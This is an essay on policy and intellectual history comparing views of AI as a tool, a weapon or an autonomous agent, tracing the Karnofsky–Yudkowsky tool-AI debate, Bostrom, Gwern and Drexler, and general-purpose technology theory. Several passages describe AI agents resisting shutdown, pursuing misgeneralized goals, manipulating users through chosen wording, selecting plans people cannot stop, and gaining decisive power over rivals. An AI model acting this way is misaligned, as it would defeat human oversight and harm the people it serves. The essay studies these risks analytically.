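# AI as a general-purpose tool or as an autonomous agent with military-like capabilities

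## What it means to call AI a tool, a weapon or an agent

Policymakers disagree about what kind of technology artificial intelligence (AI) is. Some group it with electricity and the internet, which people use well or badly and which took decades to spread through the economy. Others group it with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Still others expect software that pursues goals by itself and may escape the control of the company that built it.

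The tool view is the expectation that AI will do what its users direct, so that its benefits and harms depend mainly on people and institutions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they use "normal" in a sense that includes technologies as important as electricity. The word "tool" is also used in proposals for how AI should be designed. According to LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, Holden Karnofsky coined the term "tool AI" and gave the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), wants companies to build controllable tools instead of "an uncontrollable rival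 or replacement". People who propose this usually fear that companies will build AI that can't be controlled, so a supporter of tool AI need not hold the tool view.

People who see AI as a weapon expect it to give whoever controls it capabilities comparable to those of major weapons, whether or not it acts on its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that comparing AI with electricity is a useful starting point, but they think the comparison hides what matters for national security. They prefer to compare AI with the most dangerous dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military or harmful applications. Nuclear physics, for example, led to both power stations and bombs, and they expect AI to be just as central to a nation's power.

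People who hold the agent view expect AI to choose and carry out long series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) defines an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals, and argues that such a system can be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. A developer may state a goal loosely, and the system may satisfy it in a way nobody intended. The system may also learn a goal in training that produces the right behaviour in every test but diverges from the intended goal in use. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist being switched off, because it can do little to achieve the goal once it is off.

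People who call AI a tool and people who call it a weapon agree that a person is in charge, but they disagree about how much damage that person can do with it. Those who call AI an agent think a person may not be in charge, whether the possible damage is large or small.

### Agency, generality and reach

Much of the public debate conflates three properties of an AI system: its agency (who decides its next action), its generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and its reach (how much harm it could do).

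Of the three terms, "agent" is the hardest to define. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and found autonomy in all of them. They grade autonomy on a six-step scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At the bottom, the system can act only as its principal (the person or people it acts for) dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks independently but still needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At the top, it does everything without oversight. They grade the complexity of a system's goals separately, from a single goal it pursues directly up to goals it generates for itself.

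A landmine shows why the second scale is necessary. Nobody decides when it goes off, so if autonomy only meant a lack of supervision, a landmine would be as autonomous as anything could be, even though its goal is extremely simple. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, takes up a stricter test from the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on its own observations and learning. A landmine's designer settled everything in advance, so by this test it has almost no autonomy. The kind of agency that worries people requires both that the system works out its own steps and that nobody approves them.

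Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale runs from mastery of one game to the whole range of human cognitive work. Generality is easily confused with being a general-purpose technology, which in economics means one that is used across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Being able to do many tasks is not enough to make a system a general-purpose technology, and a technology such as electricity can be one without having any agency.

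Reach is how much harm a system could do, to how many targets, and how well defended those targets are. The closest measure in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel is efficacy, which combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment counts least and the physical world counts most. In between is a "mediated" environment, where the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. For the same size of effect, a system that works through a person scores one level below one that acts physically. This lower score is reasonable when deciding how closely to supervise an agent. It suits the weapon view badly, because there the person acting on the output is the threat. A pathogen is no less lethal because a terrorist made it by following a program's instructions. Efficacy also leaves out the targets' defences, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel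 offer the scores as rough guides that need adjusting for each use.

The three properties vary independently. On their scales, a Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5, a chat assistant without tools, scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. A chat assistant can discuss nearly anything, but Aguirre told the podcast network TWiT that such systems "sit there until you ask them to do something". A program that only designed toxins would have neither agency nor generality, but its reach could be enormous.

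An agent skilled at network attack combines all three. If somebody tells it to get into a company's computers, it scans the network, picks a weakness, writes code to exploit it, uses the passwords it finds to enter the next machine, and then starts on a hundred other companies in parallel. The language model inside it is general-purpose and could as easily have drafted contracts. If the agent attacks only the companies it was told to attack, it supports the view of AI as a weapon. If it also attacks a company that nobody named, it supports the view of AI as an agent as well. An AI office assistant that deletes files it was never told to touch supports only the agent view, because it acted without direction but has little reach. Evidence for one view is therefore not evidence for the other, although people tend to treat news of an AI-run attack as evidence for both.

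These properties also depend on how a model is set up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile once a developer connects it to a browser, a bank account or a robot arm. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals, but they acknowledge that anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve some aim, doing that and reporting the result. A regulator assessing how much agency a system has must therefore look at the software around the model and the permissions the system holds.

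### What each view assumes

The table compares the assumptions. The tool column follows Narayanan and Kapoor, the weapon column mostly follows Hendrycks and colleagues, and the agent column mostly follows Bengio and colleagues.

| | Tool view | Weapon view | Agent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of intent | Users, companies and governments | Hostile states and terrorists | The system, whose goals may differ from its developer's though nobody means harm |
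| Speed of spread | Slow, because organisations take decades to change how they work | Fast, once someone publishes or steals a trained model | As fast as a system can copy itself onto available computers |
| Scarcity | Low: the know-how is public and costs keep falling | High for advanced chips, which play the part uranium played | Computing power limits how capable and how numerous agents can be |
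| Attack and defence | Often favours defenders, provided they have good AI too | Favours attackers in biology and against critical infrastructure | Turns on whether people can detect and stop a system that may deceive them |
| Where people can intervene | At the point of use, and at the targets of misuse | Before a hostile actor obtains the chips or the model | In design and testing, and at each action while the system runs |
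| Policy | Rules on use, liability, resilience | Denial, security, deterrence | Testing, containment, limits on autonomy |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. For example, when Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, they explicitly mean its use, not its availability. A product can reach everyone overnight, but people will still need years to rearrange their work around it. This is a good argument about productivity but a weaker one about terrorism, because an attack needs only one adopter. Slow adoption may even make matters worse if attackers take up new tools in a month and water companies take ten years.

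The two camps also have different targets in mind when they discuss attack and defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think of defenders who use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone else finds them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a program with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can hold up well. They worry about power grids and water systems, where software may go unrepaired for years or decades because the system cannot stop running or the firm that wrote the code has closed. Both descriptions can be true, and the remaining dispute is over how much of what a society depends on can be updated as Chrome is. Defence is harder still in biology, since a pathogen multiplies by itself while a cure takes time to develop.

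The disagreement over scarcity is harder to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, that the cost of training is insignificant to a well-funded state, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower the barrier every year. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect reply with two separate controls, one on chips, whose location governments would track, and one on weights, the numbers that training produces and that amount to the model itself. Chip controls can slow down an actor who wants to train or run a system at scale, but they do little about weights that have already leaked, or about an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it.

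Each set of assumptions leads to a different policy. If the user is the source of harm, it makes sense to act where the model is used. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, so they would put the defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. Safety regulation and liability then make companies bear the cost of their own carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that liability has limits, notably because it is hard to prove what caused a harm, and they emphasise resilience more, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning.

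Under the weapon view, measures such as lawsuits come too late. A lawsuit may make a careless company more careful, but it will not deter a hostile intelligence service or an attacker who expects to die. This view therefore emphasizes denying access by controlling chips, securing model weights and screening customers, and it relies on deterrence between states that can't be denied access.

Denial does little about an agent that misbehaves inside the laboratory of the country that built it. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting what such a system knows, what actions it can take and how far ahead it can plan. They also suggest having a separate, non-agentic AI estimate the chance of harm from each proposed action and block the dangerous ones. These measures do little against a government that approves of what its obedient system is doing.

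Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining policies from each view would work. Keeping powerful models in few hands might help to contain an uncontrollable system, but it concentrates the market and exposes everybody to the same flaws. Open models have the opposite effects. They make an exception for measures such as transparency, which help whichever view is right. They also explicitly exclude military AI, which they say needs separate analysis, so even the most careful statement of the tool view leaves part of the weapon view unchallenged.

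### Three lenses

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) sorts these positions differently, viewing AI through risk, transformation and continuity. Through the risk lens, AI resembles nuclear technology because its failures could be irreversible. Makrehchi notes, however, that fission requires rare materials and complex facilities, whereas anyone can copy a model at little cost once its weights are public. He proposes audits, incident reporting, safety testing and export controls, all of which would have to keep pace with software. Through the transformation lens, AI resembles the Industrial Revolution and calls for retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. Through the continuity lens, AI is the fourth wave of computing, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, and people should again expect widespread use, production dominated by a few firms,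 and a loss of privacy.

Makrehchi regards the lenses as complementary. He argues that familiar means can govern most uses of AI, while the extreme ones need separate preparations. This is a sensible description, and it explains how one person can hold several of the views at once. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, list loss of control as a threat in its own right, alongside hostile states and terrorists. It is less useful as a guide to policy because of the conflict over open models.

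The sorting also splits the tool view in two and combines the agent and weapon views. Transformation and continuity are both versions of the tool view, one about the economy and the other about the computer industry. Under the risk lens, Makrehchi lists both agents that act without regard to human aims and the use of AI for biological or cyber attack. His remedies are mixed in the same way. Export controls address the weapon view by keeping a capability away from a rival, but they don't change the exporter's own agents. A test for disobedience addresses the agent view, but a system that does exactly what a criminal asks will pass it.

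## 2008 to 2019: whether general AI could be built as a tool

The argument over tools and agents began with a small group of writers trying to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the mental work people do. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published a paper on the drives such systems would probably develop. He defined an AI as something that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world, which excluded any system without goals. The same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the research charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then the Singularity Institute), rejected the idea of an AI that only answered questions. He thought that answering a hard question took many choices about what to learn and which lines of thought to follow, and that a system would need goals to make them.

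Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the Singularity Institute had assumed AGI would be an agent without arguing for it. People were asking him whether the Institute deserved their money. He debated the assumption with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's major donors, in a phone call and a long series of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). A year later Karnofsky published a critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and a LessWrong reader reposted the part about tools as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

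### Karnofsky's route planner

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like that route can change the settings and look at another. Tricking her would serve no purpose, because the program isn't designed to get her to take any particular road.

He made the distinction more exact by writing out two sets of instructions that begin with the same step. Given a fixed body of data D and a quantity P that the user wants to be large, the system predicts what each possible action would lead to and picks the action A with the highest predicted P:

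A = argmax over a of P(f(a, D))

Here f is the prediction function, and "argmax" means the action a for which the value is greatest. An agent then executes A, while a tool only displays A, along with the intermediate outcomes it expects and the other actions that scored well. If a programmer can separate the calculation from what follows, the programmer can choose to build either one. Karnofsky believed that most modern software allowed this separation. IBM's Watson, which answered by itself on the quiz show Jeopardy!, could just as easily have listed its best guesses with a score beside each.

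He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued that practically all software could run as a tool, and that software kept overtaking people in new fields. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself consists of considering and scoring possible actions before taking any of them. He thought a tool would be far safer than an agent because people could read its predictions before acting on them.

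Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. Some people thought AGI would have to come from a program that rewrote its own code and would therefore end up as an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, producing a new tool. Others objected that a system has to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky proposed holding the data fixed and letting the tool recommend what to collect. He granted that somebody might build an agent anyway to get ahead of rival teams, but he thought a programmer that reckless wouldn't apply anyone's safety theory, so the remedy was security against such people.

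Karnofsky's emails to Tallinn are more alarming than the essay. He wrote that a tool AGI would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Its owner could ask for superweapon designs, and whoever switched one on a day before everybody else might gain control of the world. He thought a team of people with such a tool would probably do so before any AI acted for itself. The original case for tool AI therefore included the view that it could serve as a weapon. Making a system wait for a person's decision is meant to stop it from acting against everyone's wishes, but it does not reduce what the system can do.

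Tallinn doubted that an AI built as a tool would remain one. Anyone could connect it to what he called a trivial "master" program, a loop that queries the AI for the best action, performs it and repeats. He imagined a loop that kept querying it for which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. (Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their Scientist AI.) Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop would probably be easy, but he compared it to hooking up Google Maps to drive your car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". In his summary, reproduced in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he attributed their disagreement more to philosophy and to guesses about how people would use such an AI than to computer science. Much of the later debate was about whether people would be tempted to add such a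 loop.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012) made four points in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. The first, about engineering, was that a tool and an agent both need a model of the world and some way to work out what the user wants, so the same people know how to build either one safely. He compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that someone who optimises orange sales couldn't optimise banana sales.

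He mainly argued that the English phrase "just show me the plan" doesn't specify a program. Karnofsky's version required four components that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to predict the results of actions, one to find good plans without trying them all, and one to explain the answer.

Karnofsky had sketched a tool that searches for a plan by looping through every possible action, but no real program can do that. Even a route planner uses shortcuts that may return a good route instead of the best one. Computer scientists took about 30 years to show that every Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some positions need all 20. They did it by inventing new methods and running them on a cluster of computers. A planner that outdid people at problems like that would have to do original research and write its own code. Its recommendations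 would then depend on its search method as well as on the goal that the user typed in.

Explaining a recommendation is harder still. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move as the only way to avoid losing, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. A more powerful system might output a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, when no biologist can verify how the protein will fold. The user must then take the answer on faith, so requiring her approval no longer protects her.

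This objection is serious, but it applies to some plans more than others. People can test a drug they don't understand on animals and then on a few volunteers, but they can't test a plan to reorganise a country's power grid that way. A plan that works only if everyone follows it at once can't be tried out first.

Requiring that plans be understandable is an obvious fix, but it could fail if the program chooses its words by their effect on the reader, because those words are then actions. Yudkowsky repeated an example from a LessWrong reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the system tells him that he will soon die. He believes it and ends his life, which makes the statement true and eliminates the disease at no cost.

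Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A useful plan would list steps such as "fund that laboratory, send this email, run this code" rather than "kill all humans", so people would depend on the tool's summary to know where the plan led. The rule for writing good summaries would then have to provide nearly all the safety that well-chosen goals provide in an agent. Armstrong did find one safeguard. A tool that looked for plans that would succeed wouldn't propose killing people one after another, because its users would notice and stop after the first two. But it would instead select plans that people would never want to stop or would be unable to stop.

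Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without the user's approval, and factory robots and trading programs also act on their own. He thought people notice the programs that consult them and forget the rest. His last point, that the world needs full-time specialists to compare such designs, was an argument for funding his own employer and has little bearing on tools.

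In the comments, Karnofsky proposed having the program print its plan, questioning it about the consequences, adjusting it until the plan looked safe, carrying out the plan by other means, and automating further only after many good results. Yudkowsky answered that people often can't tell what a program's internal workings refer to. His example was the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. He doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky replied that engineers regularly build interfaces to programs they couldn't follow line by line. His procedure is still a sensible way to develop software, but it relies on the person reading the plan to recognize a bad one.

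### Bostrom and the decisive strategic advantage

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares four kinds of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue long-term aims in the world. A tool, in Karnofsky's sense, isn't supposed to have aims.

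Bostrom doubted that a powerful tool would be safe just because it had no aims of its own. Programmers write ordinary software step by step, but a general problem-solver has to search for solutions, and a strong search can find methods nobody intended. In one experiment he describes, a search program that had no ambitions was set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without the usual capacitor. Its circuit worked as a radio receiver and picked up the signal from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. An oracle, which only answers questions, is easier to confine because it needs only a channel for its answers, but Bostrom warned that it could give its operators enormous power.

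He called the greatest such power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to overpower all rivals. His account of how an AI project might get one starts with the speed at which a system improves, which he writes as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. At first people supply all the effort. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, and progress accelerates unless the remaining problems get harder just as fast.

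Whether one project ends up alone in front depends on how long this takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. With the atomic bomb, for example, the Soviet Union's first test came four years after the United States'. If an AI takeoff lasted a few days, a lead of a few months would be enough to finish before anyone else had started. If it lasted decades, rivals could copy the work, steal it or catch up. If capability doubles every T months, a project that is L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead therefore makes the leader 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year.

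The leader must then turn intelligence into power. Bostrom thought the most important skills would include strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. A system that excelled at them could prepare in secret, gather resources and design new weapons before anyone reacted. This step is the most doubtful part of the account, because research needs experiments and weapons need factories, and even a brilliant designer has to wait for both. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and didn't use it to take over the world. Bostrom discusses that case and suggests that an AI might have fewer scruples and less internal disagreement than a government.

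Bostrom's argument doesn't require the AI to be an agent. A sovereign would hold the advantage itself, while an obedient oracle would give it to its owners, much as Karnofsky had told Tallinn. People who see AI as a weapon and people who see it as an agent can therefore both use the argument, though they disagree about who would end up in control.

By 2016, Karnofsky was giving the distinction between tools and agents less weight. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced the change, and Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his reasons. He had thought that experts probably ignored the Institute because they had a strong counterargument, perhaps his own about tools. But when *Superintelligence* came out, he saw no AI researcher make that argument. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system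 learns by trial and error from rewards. With that method, an effective agent may be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and the resulting system is very hard to inspect. He still saw potential in tools, but a greater risk than before that the approach would prove infeasible.

### Gwern on why people would stop approving each step

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since revised) that even if tool AIs were feasible, they would lose out to agents, because agents are worth more money and also become more intelligent.

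The economic argument starts from the premise that people would rather be driven to their destination than get excellent advice about which route to drive. Requiring a person to approve every action also slows the whole process down. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if one part of a process takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program needs to reach a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of its decisions.

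Suppose a company asks an AI to move its records to a new database. The job takes 500 steps, and an employee must approve each one. At two minutes each, the approvals take 16.7 hours, or about two working days. If the AI needs 30 seconds per step, its own work takes another 4.2 hours. Removing the approvals would save four-fifths of the total time, four times as much as making the AI infinitely fast.

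She could also spend only ten seconds on each step, which would cut the waiting to 83 minutes. But ten seconds is barely enough to read a command and click "yes", so she wouldn't really be checking the steps. The company would do better to have her approve only those that are hard to undo. If 20 of the 500 steps delete or overwrite something, spending two minutes on each would take 40 minutes. The safety of the job would then depend on how those 20 steps are selected, which the software will usually do.

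Gwern adds that the person's contribution may shrink until it is negative. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as a misclick. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's 2012 essay described the same shift in his own job. He would write a program to answer a question, and once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible.

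Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, though he expects the pressure never to go away. The argument is strongest where speed matters and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker in a nuclear power station, where an hour's delay matters little compared with an accident. It also depends on the buyer being the one who suffers the harm from mistakes. If other people suffer it, buyers will choose agents even where they do more harm than good.

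Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think about each problem, and when to consult outside software or run an experiment. Similarly, a clinical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always act as a tool by only reporting, so it will match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

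However, many of the choices in this argument take place inside the computer. Modern AI models use "attention", a method for focusing on the relevant parts of an input, and Gwern counts this as a kind of action. But choosing which word in a sentence to focus on doesn't enable a model to take money from a bank account. The argument shows that choosing computations makes a system more intelligent, but not that the system needs freedom to act in the world. The distinction between computing and acting is less sharp in work such as programming, where the best way to learn whether code works is to run it.

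### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler answered many of these arguments in *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He dropped Karnofsky's condition that a tool may never act. He argued instead that limits on a system's task, budget and time made it safe.

Drexler expected AI to keep growing out of ordinary research and development. Companies would build separate services to translate documents, design circuits and drive cars. They would also build services that help develop new ones, until little of the work needed people. Together, these services would be general because they could soon include one for any task, although no single system would do everything. AI could then speed up its own development, as Bostrom feared, without any one machine improving itself.

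A limited task can still be complex. Translating well, for example, takes broad knowledge of the world but doesn't require making plans to act on it. For large undertakings, Drexler would have some systems propose plans and others criticise them or predict their effects, and people would choose among the results. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about plans that nobody can check, because people would have expert criticism from systems that didn't write the plans. The systems would have different training and information, which would make it harder for them to work together to deceive people.

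Drexler claimed that nobody needed a single all-purpose agent to get the benefits of advanced AI, and that a world with many capable services would be better able to deal with such an agent if somebody built one. He did not claim that agents were impossible or that services were safe in bad hands.

Gwern's economic argument also applies to this proposal. If people have to connect the services and choose among the plans, they slow the system down. If another service connects them, the whole system begins to look like a single agent with specialized parts. Some jobs are also hard to divide among specialists. Someone running a company has to notice that a problem in the factory changes what to tell the bank, and separate specialists may miss that.

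Yudkowsky criticized the underlying idea in a published exchange with Richard Ngo of OpenAI in 2021. Ngo suggested a system that produces plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that it would become dangerous as soon as someone gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation, because the danger comes from the ability to plan. Tallinn had raised the same objection. It applies less to Drexler's proposal, which would spread that ability over many systems, but the proposal depends on whether developers find it worthwhile to keep those systems separate.

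### How the predictions turned out

The first AI systems that could discuss almost anything were tools. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and ChatGPT (2022) responded to text with text, which a person could use or ignore. By April 2023, developers were already connecting language models to other software so that they could carry out tasks. LessWrong readers scored the old predictions that month in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023). One reader credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI, and Gwern with foreseeing that people would turn it into agents as fast as they could. Companies have since trained models specifically to use software and work on long tasks, and the length of task a model can finish alone has grown quickly.

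Tallinn deserves more credit than he usually gets. The early agents were very close to his "master" program, with a language model answering the program's questions. Karnofsky thought no reasonable person would be tempted to let a route planner drive the car, but companies now sell rides in self-driving cars.

Karnofsky was right about what the first general systems would do but wrong about how they would work. A language model produces text from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read directly, rather than listing possible actions and scoring each one where a user can see it. He had also told Tallinn that superhuman chess programs came from people finding the right algorithm, not from a program teaching itself from the rules, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did teach itself that way. He had better reason to doubt that the same method would produce AGI, since it would seem to need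 a perfect simulation of the real world. Language models avoided that need by learning from what people had written.

Yudkowsky was right that the systems would be opaque and that much software would act without asking. He was too pessimistic about one of his four missing components, the one for understanding what the user wants. Another reader in the 2023 thread recalled a standard thought experiment about a machine told to fill a cauldron, which goes to absurd lengths to make sure it is full. A language model given that request would probably use common sense, because it learned language by imitating people who have it. This is progress, although a system can understand an instruction and still not follow it.

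Gwern's claim about intelligence held up less well than his economic claim. GPT-3 acquired most of its knowledge by predicting text that people had chosen, without taking any actions. Gwern acknowledges that it could imitate agents well after this training. Reinforcement learning became important later, when developers used it to improve models' reasoning and use of software.

Drexler expected many specialised services, but a single model now translates, writes code and drafts contracts. His division of labour survives in another form, since developers often have one model check another's work. Bostrom's argument that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage is hard to assess. No project has gained one, and several companies have stayed within months of each other, which fits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. But his argument is mainly about the period after AI systems take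 over most of the work of improving themselves, so a close race before then is little evidence for or against it.

Nobody has shown that a general AI must be an agent. Developers had general systems that only answered questions and added the ability to act because customers would pay for it. Proposals since 2025 to build AI without agency therefore face a commercial incentive as well as a technical problem.

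## 2016 to 2024: AI in policy as a general-purpose technology

While a small group debated whether general AI could remain a tool, most governments took their idea of AI from economic history. Officials and security scholars applied economists' theory of how electricity and computers changed the economy to AI. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Ng popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity". The comparison suits the tool view, since electricity has no aims and does nothing until somebody finds a use for it.

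### Why the benefits arrive late

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the theory its usual form in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). They gave a general-purpose technology three features: wide use, continual improvement and further inventions by its users. These exclude many common technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, give the example of the screw, which nearly every industry uses, but only to fasten things together.

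The benefits of a general-purpose technology arrive late because its users must also invent ways to use it. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine, so the machines had to stand along the shaft. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft saved very little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Electric motors supplied just under 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, but the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about half a century after the first industrial electric generators.

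A factory owner with a working steam engine had good reason to delay switching to electric motors. Suppose that rebuilding a factory around electric motors makes it 30 percent more productive, and that owners rebuild only when a building wears out, after 40 years. After ten years, a quarter of the factories have been rebuilt, and the industry produces 7.5 percent more than it otherwise would. That is a gain of about 0.7 percent a year, which a mild recession could hide.

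Bresnahan and Trajtenberg added that makers and users of a general-purpose technology both invest too little, because neither collects the benefit that its investment gives the other. A motor maker earns more from a better motor if factories are ready for it, and a factory gains more from a new layout if better motors are coming.

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared the American economy in the electrical era, which they date from 1894 to 1930, with the computer era from 1971. Productivity growth tended to be lower in both than at other times, and it slowed at the start of each. Low growth is therefore compatible with a technology that will later transform the economy. A technology that never does so would produce the same figures, so the theory is hard to test before a transformation has happened. Ding and Dafoe mention a study of five industrial countries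 that questioned how much even electricity raised productivity, although later work using patents found a general gain.

### Electricity and military power

The political scientist Michael Horowitz brought the idea into security studies. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) sorted technologies by what people design them to do. Engineers design a missile to damage a target and a railway to carry things, but electricity has no single purpose. Horowitz grouped AI with electricity and called AI "the ultimate enabler". Project Maven, for example, was a Pentagon programme to pick out objects in drone video, the same underlying task as tagging holiday photographs. AI could also steer uncrewed vehicles or help commanders make forecasts. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise compared AI to electricity or the combustion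 engine rather than to a nuclear device or a battleship (CNAS, 2018).

If AI is an enabler, a country's gains depend on how well its armed forces use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of it as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook the British navy.

Horowitz left open who would gain most from AI. If private companies kept leading the research and armies needed much the same algorithms as companies, AI would spread quickly and the gap between the United States and its rivals would narrow. But early adopters would keep their lead if the most valuable military uses came from defence research, which is harder to copy, or if only the richest states and companies could afford the computing.

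He limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning programs built for one kind of task, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. He expected only narrow AI to have much effect on armies over the next two decades, and he cited surveys in which just half of AI researchers thought an AI would be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. That limit was sensible in 2018, but ChatGPT appeared four years later, and his argument doesn't automatically extend to it.

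Ding and Dafoe took the comparison more literally and asked what electricity had done for armies and navies up to World War I. Many people at the time expected it to produce superweapons. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into a German "death ray". He dismissed it and worked on detecting aircraft by radio instead. The military uses that mattered were mostly like this one, and included telegraphs, searchlights, radio interception and the central control of a battleship's guns. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

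Electricity also helped armies by powering the factories that supplied them. Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the start of World War I, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity for such increases, although wartime budgets must have mattered at least as much.

After Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, armed forces took decades to adopt radio fully. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to make full use of radio, partly because senior officers thought that receiving orders at sea would weaken their authority aboard ship.

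Ding and Dafoe predict from this history that broad adoption matters more than being first. Russia was the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle, in 1904, and Japan sent officers to study its electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had 25 telephones. German forces learned that army's marching orders from its own communications, and they captured 100,000 men. To check whether Russia was simply backward, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology, and found Russia much closer to Britain.

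Applied to AI, the theory predicts an advantage for a country with many competent engineers, and an army that can draw on them, over a country with a few star researchers and the best model. It also implies that the main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, if the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s correspond to the first dynamos. Ding and Dafoe accept that adoption may be getting faster. They disagree with Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI would spread easily to weaker armies, because buying a single AI system isn't enough to spread the technology throughout a military.

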